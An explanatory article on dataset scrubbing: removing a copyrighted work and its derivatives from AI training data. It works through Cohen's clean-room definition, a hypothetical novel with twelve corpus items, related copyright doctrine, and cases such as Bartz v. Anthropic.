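# Dataset scrubbing: removing a protected work and everything derived from it from AI training data

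## What is dataset scrubbing, and what is it for?

Dataset scrubbing is the removal of a copyrighted work, and everything derived from it, from an AI model's training data. A model trained on the remaining data should have had no "access" to the work, as copyright law uses the term. The computer scientist Aloni Cohen formally defined the operation in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026). The idea behind it is older. Since the 1980s, engineers who wanted to match a rival's software without copying it have deliberately avoided seeing the original.

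Suppose a novelist finds that a chatbot can recite pages of her book, and asks the company that runs it to take the book out. The company deletes the e-book from its training data and trains its next model without it. Much of the novel may still be in the data, in other documents that contain some of her writing. Reviewers quoted its best paragraphs, readers typed out whole chapters on a forum, and a fan site hosts a scan under another file name, with a few hundred scanning errors. There is also a Spanish translation, and a film script that keeps most of the dialogue.

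CommonCanvas is an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that its training set contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's pictures of Mickey Mouse. It does contain people's own photographs that show the character, such as those taken at Disney World. The photographers had the right to license their photographs but not the character. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produced images that a court could find too close to Disney's.

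### How a novel gets into a model's weights

A training set, or corpus, is the collection of text, images or other material from which a developer builds a model. For a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Over and over during training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns probabilities to what might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it responds to any input. Once training ends, the developer needs only the weights to run the model, so deleting a work from the corpus at that point doesn't change the existing model.

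The developer also can't delete the novel from the model's weights. Bogen and colleagues observe that a training set works more or less like a database, where a person can find an entry and delete it. The weights have no such entry, because training spreads each document's effect over numbers that also carry the effects of all the others. So the dependable way to keep a document from influencing a model is to remove it from the training set before training starts.

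A useful model mostly produces new text in familiar patterns, but it can also memorise some stretches of its training data and reproduce them exactly or nearly so. Boaz Barak gave an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in the 2023 blog post *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. When Barak typed in the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, GPT-3 supplied the rest of the first page. Barak added that the passage probably occurs many times in GPT-3's training data, and that removing duplicates reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a famous book, and it also gives a developer who wants to remove the book more places to search.

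### What copyright covers

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds of a work, but anyone can use the work's ideas and facts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, states this rule in its model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024). Cohen gives the example of a cookbook, where copyright can cover the text and photographs but not the method of cooking a dish. A scrub therefore doesn't need to erase every trace of the novel. It can leave in an encyclopedia entry that gives the novel's subject and publication date.

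The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works". This includes abridgments, condensations, translations, dramatizations, film versions, fictionalizations, musical arrangements, sound recordings, art reproductions, and "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Editorial revisions and annotations also count if together they amount to an original work.

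That catch-all is broad, but according to the Ninth Circuit's *17.15 Copyright Interests—Derivative Work*, a derivative work must actually incorporate the earlier one, either literally or nonliterally. In a 2024 dispute between Oracle and Rimini Street, the court refused to treat a program as derivative merely because it ran together with Oracle's software. The same instruction divides the rights in a lawful derivative, so the translator owns what she added and the novelist keeps her rights in whatever came from the novel.

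Those retained rights still apply when someone copies the text from a later version. *Enter. Mgmt. Ltd. Inc. v. Construx Software Builders, Inc* (2023), a Ninth Circuit case, concerned a registered chart called *Aligning for Success*. The trial judge had told the jury that a defendant who copied a work other than that chart had created his own version independently. The appeals panel held that this was wrong, because an author can sue someone who copies from a derivative work, to the extent that the copied material came from the original. If courts reason about models in the same way, a novelist keeps her rights in a passage that reached the model through the film script, and deleting the e-book does not defeat her claim.

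To win, the novelist would have to prove copying. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a plaintiff usually proves copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Access means that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to view, read, hear or copy the plaintiff's work before creating their own. The Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined* allows circumstantial proof of access, such as a chain of events linking the work to the defendant or evidence that the work circulated widely. A bare possibility of access is not enough, and being available on a website does not by itself show that a work circulated widely.

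A model's training set can be checked. Barak suggests that the natural reading of "access" is that a model had access to a work if the work was in its training set, though Barak's framework allows other readings. Taken strictly, this reading would clear the company in the novelist's case because the e-book is gone, even though the translation, the script and the retyped chapters remain. A definition of scrubbing therefore has to cover those as well.

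Substantial similarity is harder to determine. Judges in the Ninth Circuit first compare specific expressive elements objectively, with the help of experts. If the claim survives, a jury decides whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works alike in "total concept and feel", as the Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity—Extrinsic Test; Intrinsic Test* describes it. No one has turned this into a formula that works across genres, and Bogen and colleagues see no measure of similarity that a program could apply to every work. A developer can search a corpus for matching strings of words but cannot write a query for works that are too similar in total concept and feel.

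Similarity alone does not make a work a copy. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court imagined two poets who, each ignorant of the other, write the same poem. Both poems are original, and neither poet has infringed. This is called independent creation. Access and similarity together create a presumption of copying, but a defendant can rebut it by showing independent creation. In a 1971 Ninth Circuit case over jewelled pins, the court upheld a finding that the defendants had designed their pin independently, even though they had seen the plaintiff's pin and theirs was obviously similar.

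Scrubbing is meant to put a model in the position of one of those poets. If nothing in the training set carries the novel's expression, any resemblance in the output must come from chance, shared ideas or something the user typed. The analogy has limits in court, because a plaintiff who shows a "striking" similarity need not prove access separately. Scrubbing also does not address whether training on the novel was lawful, which in the United States depends largely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

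### Three places to intervene

A developer can act at three points to keep a target work (the work whose influence they want to remove) out of a model's output.

| Intervention | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Removing data before training | The training set, from which the developer then trains a new model | Any copy or derivative work that the search missed |
| Altering a trained model | The weights | The training set |
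| Blocking outputs | The software around the model, such as filters on requests and replies | The training set and the weights |

Dataset scrubbing belongs in the top row. Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", but it is expensive because the developer discards an existing model and pays to train another. For today's largest models, this is often infeasible. The expense is the main reason for research on unlearning, which tries to change a trained model's weights until it resembles a model that was never trained on the data.

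Filters cost far less, but a filter has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter for Spiderman will probably need training on pictures of Spiderman. A novelist who wants the company to stop holding her book would instead get a system that must keep some representation of the book to block it. A filter would probably not satisfy a court order or statute that required the company to delete training data. But deleting data does not guarantee clean output, as the Mickey Mouse images show. Bogen and colleagues therefore treat removal and suppression as separate goals, and much of the confusion over what developers promise comes from conflating them.

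Removal also hinders lawful uses. Copyright permits a good deal of parody, criticism and commentary, and a model trained without the novel's expression has less material to draw on when a user asks for any of these. No removal method can identify in advance which future uses of a document would have been fair.

### From clean rooms to counterfactual models

The model for this is the software industry's clean room. In the early 1980s, several companies wanted to sell computers that ran the same programs as IBM's personal computer. They needed a BIOS, the small built-in program that starts the machine and connects its parts, but IBM held the copyright in its own BIOS and pursued firms that copied it. Phoenix Technologies split the job between two groups. One studied IBM's code and wrote a specification of everything it did, without quoting any of it. The other, with no prior knowledge of IBM's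 BIOS, wrote a new program from that specification. Only ideas, not expression, passed between the groups, so any similarity to IBM's code would be independent creation. Phoenix announced in July 1984 that it would license the product, and stressed that its programmer had never worked with Intel's processors, the kind in IBM's machine.

A clean room can also produce evidence, as it did in a case between Intel and the Japanese firm NEC. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the instructions inside a processor that control its circuits. In 1989 the federal judge William Gray ruled that copyright covers microcode but that NEC had not infringed. Both sides welcomed parts of the ruling, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. NEC had not built its product in a strict clean room, but during the litigation it hired an outside contractor to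 write microcode from specifications alone. Parts of the contractor's code still came out similar to Intel's, and Gray concluded that the need for compatibility explained those similarities. The clean room served as a control experiment, showing what a competent person without access to Intel's code would have written. *NEC v. Intel* (Elkins, 1990) is a guide to using such procedures as evidence, and Cohen takes from it the definition of a clean room as "conditions guaranteeing independent design and foreclosing the possibility of copying".

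Computer scientists carried the control experiment over to AI. In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Barak proposed near access-freeness, a condition under which a model's outputs must stay statistically close to those of a "safe" model that had no access to the work. Niva Elkin-Koren and three co-authors objected that copies, derivatives or snippets elsewhere in the training data would undermine any guarantee that failed to account for them. Cohen agreed, and built the point into a definition of scrubbing that first appeared in 2025. Under this definition, scrubbing removes every item that "stems from" the target work, meaning every item whose possession counts as access to that work for copyright purposes. Licensed items are removed too because, Cohen notes, even a licensed derivative could lead a model to copy the original without permission.

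Nobody carries out this removal in Cohen's argument, which uses the scrubbed dataset and the clean-room model that would result from training on it only for comparison, much as NEC used its contractor. The developer trains the real model on the full dataset, and the guarantee is that a user who would be very unlikely to copy with the clean-room model should also be unlikely to copy with the real one. Cohen can assume a full record of which works stem from which because the proofs never require anyone to compile it.

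A developer that answers the novelist's request by deleting data has no such record. It has to find the forum posts, the misspelled scan and the translation among billions of documents, decide which documents count, and pay for the new training run. Whatever it misses goes into the new model. NEC's task was much easier, since it could keep its contractor ignorant of the microcode by not handing it over.

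The difference matters most when a company wants to use a retrained model as evidence. A developer facing a lawsuit might train another model without the plaintiff's book, show that it still produces the disputed passage, and argue independent creation. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because other copies or derivative works may have supplied the passage. A plaintiff who shows that the passage disappears when the book is removed has a somewhat better argument, but not a safe one, because training involves chance, such as in the order of documents, and two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt quite differently.

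## Which works have to be removed?

A scrub of the novel has to remove every work that counts, for copyright purposes, as giving access to it. Cohen uses a copyright dependency graph to record which works these are. Each point in the graph is a work, with arrows to all the works that stem from it.

### The definition

The graph is G = (W, E), where W is the set of all possible works of some kind, such as all possible texts, and E is the set of arrows. An arrow (w, w′) in E means that w′ stems from w. Cohen assumes that every work stems from itself, so each point has an arrow to itself. All other arrows point forward in time, because no work can stem from a later one.

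A dataset D is a list of works, and the same work can appear on it many times. C is the set of works that are in copyright today. For any given dataset, Cohen divides C into two parts:

- C_D contains every copyrighted work c for which D holds at least one item that stems from c. Having D counts as having access to these works.
- C_−D contains all the other copyrighted works. Having D gives no access to them.

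The scrub then takes one line to write:

scrub(D, c) = (w ∈ D : (c, w) ∉ E)

Scrubbing c from D means deleting every item w in D for which there is an arrow from c to w. If this deletes nothing, D never gave access to c.

Cohen explains the arrows in two slightly different ways. In the main text, they capture the legal concept of access, while in a table of symbols, "stems from" means being a derivative work. For example, a book review that quotes three paragraphs of the novel is hardly an adaptation of it, but anyone who has the review has those paragraphs. The access reading suits scrubbing better, since a model can learn the paragraphs from the review as easily as from the novel.

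### One novel and twelve items

Suppose the novelist's book is called *Nine Winters Ashore*. It retells the folk tale of the selkie, a seal that turns into a woman when she takes off her skin. In the traditional story, a fisherman hides the skin and marries her, and years later she finds it and returns to the sea. The novelist moves the story to a herring cannery in the 1950s. Her heroine, Ishbel Rae, keeps the cannery's accounts and tracks down the skin after noticing an unexplained insurance payment in the ledger.

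The novel is the target work, c. The corpus D has twelve items.

| Item | What it contains | Arrow from c? |
|---|---|---|
| w1, pirated copy | The full text, letter for letter | Yes |
| w2, retyped excerpt | One chapter, with typing errors | Yes |
| w3, licensed translation | The whole novel in Spanish | Yes |
| w4, licensed film script | Most of the novel's dialogue, plus new scenes | Yes |
| w5, review of the film | Comments on the acting, and two lines that the scriptwriter added | Disputed |
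| w6, fan fiction | A new story about Ishbel, set twenty years later | Disputed |
| w7, parody | A comic rewrite of the opening chapter | Yes |
| w8, review with quotations | A critic's verdict and three paragraphs of the novel | Yes |
| w9, plot summary | An encyclopedia's 600-word account of the story | Disputed |
| w10, AI-written study guide | A scene-by-scene retelling that a chatbot produced from the film script | Yes |
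| w11, unrelated novel | Another selkie story, by someone who never read c | No |
| w12, folk tale | A nineteenth-century printed version | No |

Drawn out, the arrows that matter are these:

```
w12 → c
c   → w1, w2, w3, w4, w7, w8, w10
c   ⇢ w5, w6, w9        (disputed)
w4  → w5, w10
```

The pirated copy's text is identical to the novel's, so w1 and c are the same point in the graph. The loop covers both, so the copy needs no separate arrow. The retyped excerpt is a different text, if only by a few letters, so someone has to draw an arrow for it.

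scrub(D, c) is (w11, w12) if all three disputed arrows belong in the graph, and (w5, w6, w9, w11, w12) if none of them does. The three disputes allow eight possible answers, which leave between two and five items in the scrubbed corpus. A developer who deleted only the pirated copy would keep eleven items, and c would still be in C_D.

Works have to be removed even if they are lawful. This includes the translation and the script, which the novelist licensed, and items that are fair use. Cohen accepts an objection from Elkin-Koren and her co-authors that applies to copies and snippets whether or not they are fair use, and one of Cohen's examples counts a parody of the *Abbey Road* album cover as stemming from the cover. The review with quotations is probably lawful too, because the fair-use statute, reprinted in CALI's *Chapter 12*, lists criticism and comment among the purposes for which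 copying "is not an infringement". But the review still contains the three paragraphs that the critic quoted.

The scrub keeps or deletes whole items, so it deletes the critic's own sentences along with the quotations. How much other text is lost depends on how the developer has divided up the corpus. If a long forum thread is a single item and one post contains the retyped chapter, the scrub deletes the entire thread.

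The folk tale stays because it is older than the novel, so no arrow can run from c to it, and because the novelist doesn't own it. According to a note in the U.S. Code (2014), copyright in a new version covers only what the later author added and doesn't change the status of the earlier material. The unrelated novel also stays, because its author used the same free material and took nothing from c.

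### Ideas and expression in a retelling

The fan fiction and the plot summary clearly draw on the novel. The dispute is over whether anything they use belongs to the novelist. Jed Rakoff (2017) had to decide this in *Penguin Random House LLC et al v. Frederick Colting et al*, a federal case in New York about KinderGuides, a series of illustrated children's books that retold four novels, including *Breakfast at Tiffany's* and *The Old Man and the Sea*. The publishers of the series admitted working from the novels but argued that they had taken only "fictional facts", stock characters and standard plots, and that Hemingway's book was just a "man versus nature" story.

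Rakoff rejected all of this. Anyone can use general plot ideas, but the characters and events an author invents are expression. The guide to *The Old Man and the Sea* was about Santiago, a particular fisherman who has gone 84 days without catching a fish and supports the New York Yankees. The publishers lost on nine counts of infringement, one of which concerned only the character Holly Golightly.

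The study guide in the corpus is much like the KinderGuides, which also contained story summaries, lists of characters, quiz questions and analysis. Rakoff held that those books were unauthorised derivative works. The arrow to w10 is therefore fairly well supported, at least if the guide uses the novel's characters and events. The scrub only concerns what the guide took from the novel, so it doesn't matter whether anyone owns a copyright in text that a chatbot wrote.

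The Holly Golightly count also supports drawing an arrow to the fan fiction, provided that Ishbel is a distinctive enough character. The selkie who longs for the sea comes from the folk tale, but the novelist invented the cannery bookkeeper who finds her skin by auditing the accounts. A story that reuses her probably takes protected expression even if it copies no sentence. If the fan writer had kept only the name and the longing, the case for an arrow would be much weaker.

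Plot summaries are harder to classify because they are shorter. In October 2025 another New York judge, Sidney Stein, considered summaries in a lawsuit by authors against OpenAI. He refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the claims about ChatGPT's outputs, relying on two outputs about books by George R.R. Martin, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) explains that Stein set aside stock themes, stock characters and abstract ideas, and asked whether what remained was substantially similar to Martin's work. He concluded that a reasonable jury could find that it was, because the summaries condensed Martin's plots, characters and settings. Stein had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about summaries of New York Times articles,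 which mostly repeated facts and differed from the articles in style, tone and length.

The ruling let the claims go forward but did not find infringement. It also concerned a model's output, whereas the encyclopedia's summary would be training data. A developer can still use the same comparison to judge whether the summary contains any of the novelist's expression. "A selkie finds her skin and goes home" contains none, but six hundred words that follow Ishbel from the ledger to the insurance office and down to the harbour probably contain some. No word count separates the two. Under the test that Rakoff applied, the copied material must be protected and more than trivial in quantity.

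The OpenAI case may soon produce a decision on fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, and that on November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. A victory for OpenAI could change what developers may lawfully train on, but it would not remove an arrow from the graph, because a work copied under fair use has still been copied.

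### Derivatives of derivatives

The scrub function checks only for a direct arrow from c to an item and does not follow paths through other works. The chatbot wrote the study guide from the film script and never had access to the novel. If someone recorded only each item's immediate source, the graph would have an arrow from the novel to the script and another from the script to the guide. The scrub would then delete the script but keep the guide, although the guide retells Ishbel's story scene by scene. For the definition to work, the graph must also contain a direct arrow from the novel to the guide, c → w10.

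One possible repair is to follow every path and delete the work at its end. That would remove the guide, but also the film review (w5) at the end of the path c → w4 → w5. The only dialogue in the review is two lines that the scriptwriter added. Under the rule in the U.S. Code note, those lines fall under the copyright in the script, and the Ninth Circuit's *Construx* ruling gives the novelist no claim to them. So the better view is that the review gives no access to the novel. The review stays on the disputed list because Cohen's gloss, "derivative work", leaves room to argue that whatever descends from the film also descends from the book.

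Neither shortcut produces the right graph, so someone has to assess how much of the novelist's own expression remains in each item after the steps that led from the novel to it.

If the film review stays, the scrubbed corpus gives no access to the novel but still gives access to the film script, which the review quotes. Each scrub clears only one target, so clearing the script requires a separate calculation, scrub(D, w4), which deletes the script, the film review and the study guide. It leaves the pirated novel in place because the novel came before the script.

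### Who draws the arrows

Cohen assumes that the law supplies the graph, and treats substantial similarity and the "ideas" of a work in the same way. The theorems therefore hold however a court interprets those terms, but they don't help a developer decide what to do with the plot summary. Cohen concedes that anyone applying the framework in practice would have to work with the graph itself, which depends on "squishy" legal standards and on data outside the dataset.

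Some of that outside data is other texts. Recognising the retyped chapter as the novelist's requires a copy of the novel, and classifying the film review requires the script as well. The rest is information about how the works were written, which may not be recorded anywhere. Suppose w11 contains a scene much like one in *Nine Winters Ashore*. There is an arrow between the two if w11's author had read the novel and borrowed the scene, but not if she had never come across it. The files are the same in both cases, so a program that reads only the files cannot draw the graph.

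A person with the right expertise can do better, and Cohen thinks they could plausibly decide whether two given items stem from the same copyrighted work. Scrubbing a single novel would require one such judgement for every item in the corpus, which means twelve here but billions for a web-scale corpus.

### A definition based on shared expression

Saha, Huang and colleagues, in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, define the material to remove by what it contains instead of where it came from. For a copyrighted work c, they write PE(c) for the class of works that share protected expression with it. The class includes exact copies and other works that preserve the expression. It excludes works that have only uncopyrightable elements in common with c. If D+ is the full training set, the items to remove and the items that remain are:

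W_c = D+ ∩ PE(c)

D− = D+ \ W_c

D−, like Cohen's scrubbed dataset, is the training data of a hypothetical model that had no access to the work. Cohen uses that model to ask whether a user's output copies the novel, while Saha and colleagues use it to ask whether the trained weights themselves contain a copy. Saha and colleagues don't offer a general way to find the items in W_c either. They observe that W_c may not include c itself, as when a corpus holds the translation but not the original, and that the parties to a lawsuit may not know in advance which items belong to W_c.

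The two definitions agree on most of the twelve items. Both remove the copies, the translation, the script, the parody, the review that quotes the novel and the study guide, and both keep the folk tale. The fan fiction and the plot summary raise the same question about ideas and expression under either definition. The film review becomes easier to classify, because it shares none of the novelist's expression and so belongs in D−.

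The two definitions could disagree about w11. Suppose that its author, who has never read *Nine Winters Ashore*, describes the selkie putting her skin back on in four sentences that nearly match the novelist's. This is a small version of the coincidence in the Supreme Court's example of the two poets. Nothing in w11 came from c, so there is no arrow between them and Cohen's scrub keeps w11. But w11 shares protected expression with c, so a literal reading of PE(c) requires removing it. Saha and colleagues may not have intended this, since they also write of works "preserving" expression, which suggests copying. If they meant copying, the definitions agree on w11 too.

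Cohen's answer seems legally better. If a model learned the four sentences from w11 and repeated them, it would be copying w11's author, who wrote them independently. But the literal reading of PE(c) has a practical advantage, because nobody has to find out what w11's author had read, and the developer avoids an argument with the novelist over where the sentences came from. Chance matches of this length are rare in prose. A developer is more likely to find chance matches in short melodies or simple logos.

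### What a misplaced line costs

If the developer draws arrows only to copies and near-copies of the English text, the translation, the film script and the study guide stay in the training data. The new model can then learn Ishbel's dialogue from the script and the whole plot from the guide, so the developer can't truthfully claim that the model had no access to the novel. Cohen calls this kind of error fatal. The aim is to find conditions that are sufficient to prevent infringement, and a condition that lets protected expression through is not sufficient. A condition that is too strict merely leaves room for improvement. It therefore makes sense to draw every disputed arrow in a proof.

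A developer who actually deletes the items loses more by being strict. Keeping all three disputed arrows removes ten of the twelve items and leaves the model with no source for the plot of *Nine Winters Ashore* or for what critics thought of it. Much of that information is not protected by copyright. The loss is trivial for one novel, but applying the same policy to all modern fiction would remove a large amount of criticism and reference writing.

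In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag reads Stein's ruling as suggesting that short summaries of popular fiction very likely infringe unless fair use protects them. He calls this a "fundamental assault" on the line between ideas and expression. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* repeats his warning that much of Wikipedia could be infringing. Both probably make the ruling sound more final than it was, since Stein only declined to dismiss the claims. But their concern also applies to scrubbing, because a cautious developer who treated every detailed plot summary as derived from its novel would delete the articles Sag is worried about.

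Deleting too much also spoils the comparison with a clean room, because Phoenix's programmer had the ideas in IBM's code, in the form of a specification. Suppose both models are asked for a selkie story with a modern setting, and the full model puts the selkie to work in a cannery but the scrubbed model never does. If the scrub removed a two-line summary that gave only the premise, the difference may show only that the idea was missing from the scrubbed model's training data. The novelist could not use the difference as evidence that the full model had copied her expression.

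The developer could avoid this choice for the plot summary by deleting the 600 words and commissioning a few new sentences that give the premise, author and publication date. Cohen's scrub only deletes, but Cohen does suggest commissioning new material, whose copyright dependencies are known from the start, as one way to build a dataset with few overlapping works. A short summary of that kind would serve the same purpose as Phoenix's specification, as long as its writer left out the ledger and the insurance payment.

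## What would a perfect scrub guarantee?

Suppose the developer correctly identifies everything derived from *Nine Winters Ashore*, including the Spanish translation and the chatbot's study guide. It deletes the novel and all of that material, then trains a new model from random starting weights on the remaining data. By Cohen's definition, the remaining data gives no access to the novel.

If the new model's output still resembles the novel, the cause must be chance, material that the novel shares with other works, or the user.

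Chance explains very little word-for-word copying. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes tests on books that a model cannot have memorised, such as sequels published after its training. The model's probability of generating the books' actual text ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶. Even at the upper end, a single Powerball ticket is about 34 million times more likely to win the jackpot. These odds apply only to exact wording. A jury can find two works too similar in total concept and feel even when they have no sentence in common, so a coincidence of that kind must be more likely, and its probability is much harder to estimate.

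Resemblance more often comes from shared material. The folk tale is still in the corpus, so a user who asks for a selkie story will probably get a hidden skin, a marriage and a return to the sea, none of which belongs to the novelist.

### What the user brings

Cohen's definition of the clean room includes the user as well as the model. The user, u, starts with some side information, aux, sends the model any number of prompts, and finishes with a work, z. The side information is everything the user knows or has from outside the model, and it may include a copy of the novel. When the developer trains on the full dataset D, the probability that the user ends up with a particular work w is:

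τ(w; aux) = Pr[z = w], where p ← Train(D) and z ← u^p(aux)

Train is the training method, p is the model it produces, and u^p(aux) is the user at work with that model. The clean-room distribution changes only the dataset:

τ_−c(w; aux) = Pr[z = w], where p ← Train(scrub(D, c)) and z ← u^p(aux)

Both probabilities account for randomness in training, in the model's replies and in the user's choices. They concern finished works, so if a user takes a paragraph from each of ten replies and rewrites the transitions, only the resulting story counts.

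The side information is the same in both lines. Scrubbing removes the novel from the training data, but the user may still have a copy. If a user pastes in the first chapter and asks for the punctuation to be corrected, the scrubbed model will return the first chapter. A user who knows the book well doesn't need to paste anything and could instead ask for a bookkeeper in a herring cannery, then an odd insurance payment in her ledger, then a sealskin at the end of the paper trail. After twenty prompts they might have a story that a court would find too similar to the novel, although the model contributed only ordinary prose. Cohen points out that no training method can prevent this, because some user can always reproduce a copyrighted work.

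Cohen therefore makes the promise only to users who would be unlikely to copy in the clean room. A user is "β-blameless" if the following holds for every copyrighted work c and any side information:

τ_−c(SubSim(C_−D ∪ {c}); aux) ≤ β

SubSim is the set of works substantially similar to those in brackets, here c and all the copyrighted works to which D never gave access. β cannot be zero, because even random typing has some chance of producing a protected work. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about one in a million or one in a billion. Even someone who owns the protected book should have some protection if they are careful. Cohen's example is a woman who is writing a children's book and has *Green Eggs and Ham* at home.

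If the developer trains on scrub(D, c), the actual model is the clean-room model for c, so a β-blameless user of that model copies the novel with probability at most β.

This is close to circular. It amounts to the claim that people who wouldn't copy when using a clean model won't copy when using a clean model. The guarantee is only useful if such people exist, and Cohen admits to having no good argument that they do, beyond the observation that people who have read a great deal still manage to write original things. Nor can anyone check whether a particular user is blameless, including the user. (Cohen's main theorem is less circular, because it concerns a model trained on the full dataset.)

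Still, the scrub protects users in a way that being careful can't. Someone who has never heard of *Nine Winters Ashore* can't recognise a page of it in a chatbot's reply. With the scrubbed model, they are about as likely to reproduce that page as a writer working alone.

### Other works, later tools and earlier models

The guarantee covers only one novel. All other books stay in the corpus unless they are derived from that novel, and the new model may reproduce long passages from some of them.

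The new model may also be able to write rather like the novelist. The corpus still contains the writers she learned from, because earlier works can't derive from later ones. It also contains later writers who picked up her manner without taking any of her expression. The model will draw on both groups when asked for a dry, unsentimental story about cannery workers. Copyright does not protect a style or a theme, so a correct scrub should leave this ability in place.

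Material can also reach the model after training. Many chatbots can search the web or read uploaded files, and the text they retrieve becomes part of the prompt. If a search turns up the fan site with the scanned novel, the scrubbed model can quote from the scan. Cohen's clean room has no search tool, though one could be counted as part of the user. A developer who adds a search tool has to separately keep the novel out of its results.

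Some companies already make a similar distinction in their contracts. OpenAI promises to cover certain users' copyright liability, but Cohen notes that its terms, as of June 2025, exclude users who had no right to the material they put in. The terms also exclude output that a user has modified or combined with another company's products.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the developer trained from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset, is much cheaper. In Cohen's notation, the existing model's weights are then part of Train, not D. If that model's training data included the novel, Train(scrub(D, c)) produces a model that had access to the novel, however carefully the developer scrubbed D.

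Fine-tuning a model on some books can even make it possible to extract other books from its original training data, according to experiments by Xinyue Liu and three co-authors that Lemley and Cooper cite. Nobody understands very well why this happens. It is a problem for Cohen's most practical suggestion, which is to apply strict copyright controls to fine-tuning sets of tens of thousands of items because no one could do the same for the data behind a large model. Those controls would guarantee only the fine-tuning set, unless someone had also scrubbed the data behind the starting model.

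The same check applies to any older model used to make the new one. Developers often use one model to write or rewrite training examples for another. If the older model was trained on the novel, the examples it produces may contain pieces of Ishbel's story, though a search of the corpus might find them. Some developers also train a new model to match an older model's next-token probabilities, which can carry information about the novel without containing any searchable text.

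### Independent creation as a defence

If the novelist sues over something the new model wrote, the developer can argue independent creation. She would normally have to show that the developer had access to her work, and the training data no longer provide that access. If the developer can prove what the data contained, its position is like that of either poet in the Supreme Court's example, where two poets write identical poems without knowing of each other.

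A user who publishes a story written with the scrubbed model may have read the novel, in which case the novelist can prove access through the user. Courts generally treat copyright infringement as a strict liability offense, so a defendant can be liable without having intended to copy. Cohen thinks this may be unjust when a model produced the resemblance, but accepts that users might be liable under existing law.

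A developer also can't use the defence for a model that it trained on the full dataset. Cohen quotes a related point that Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann made about near access-freeness, which is that someone who copied from the plaintiff can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. Arguing that a different model would have written the same passage independently seems no better. If a clean-room model does write the passage, its output may still be useful evidence that the subject left little choice of wording, as the contractor's microcode was for NEC. But it doesn't show that the full model wrote the passage independently.

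The court cases below all concern training on material that the developer did not scrub, so none of them tests the defence.

### Copies made before the scrub

Training a clean new model does not undo earlier copying. The company may have downloaded the novel from a pirate site, kept the file for years and used it to train three previous models. The novelist can sue over each of these acts, and fair use might excuse some of them but not others.

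The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* distinguished between legally acquired and pirated books. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, in 2024. In 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use and called it "quintessentially transformative", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*. He did not extend this ruling to the books Anthropic had taken from pirate libraries. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Authors and publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books (AP, 2026).

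Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies that originate from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms. It must do so within 30 days after final judgment, or after any duty to preserve evidence for litigation ends (Ropes & Gray, *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement*, 2025), and then certify the destruction in writing (Wolters Kluwer, *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*). Scanned copies are exempt (*$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*).

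Unlike a scrub, the duty therefore depends on where a file came from rather than what it contains. If Anthropic also has a scan of one of the books, it can keep the scan, along with any translation or long review it collected from another website. It could comply in full and still train its next model on much of a book's text.

None of these terms requires Anthropic to delete or retrain a model. One reason may be that, as Lieff Cabraser notes, the company certified it had not used the pirated files in any commercial model. But AP's story says Anthropic used pirated copies to train Claude, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reported that it was unclear whether the company had trained on them at all.

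Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the authors gave up only their past claims about the listed books. They kept any claims about what Anthropic did after August 25, 2025, and can still sue over a model's outputs. The agreement is not a licence to train on the books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also decided in 2025, the court held that Meta's training on books was fair use. Lemley and Cooper point out that the judge emphasised how little evidence the plaintiffs had offered of harm to the market for their work, so authors with stronger evidence might win. Where training is fair use, the developer has no duty to delete the copies it made for that purpose.

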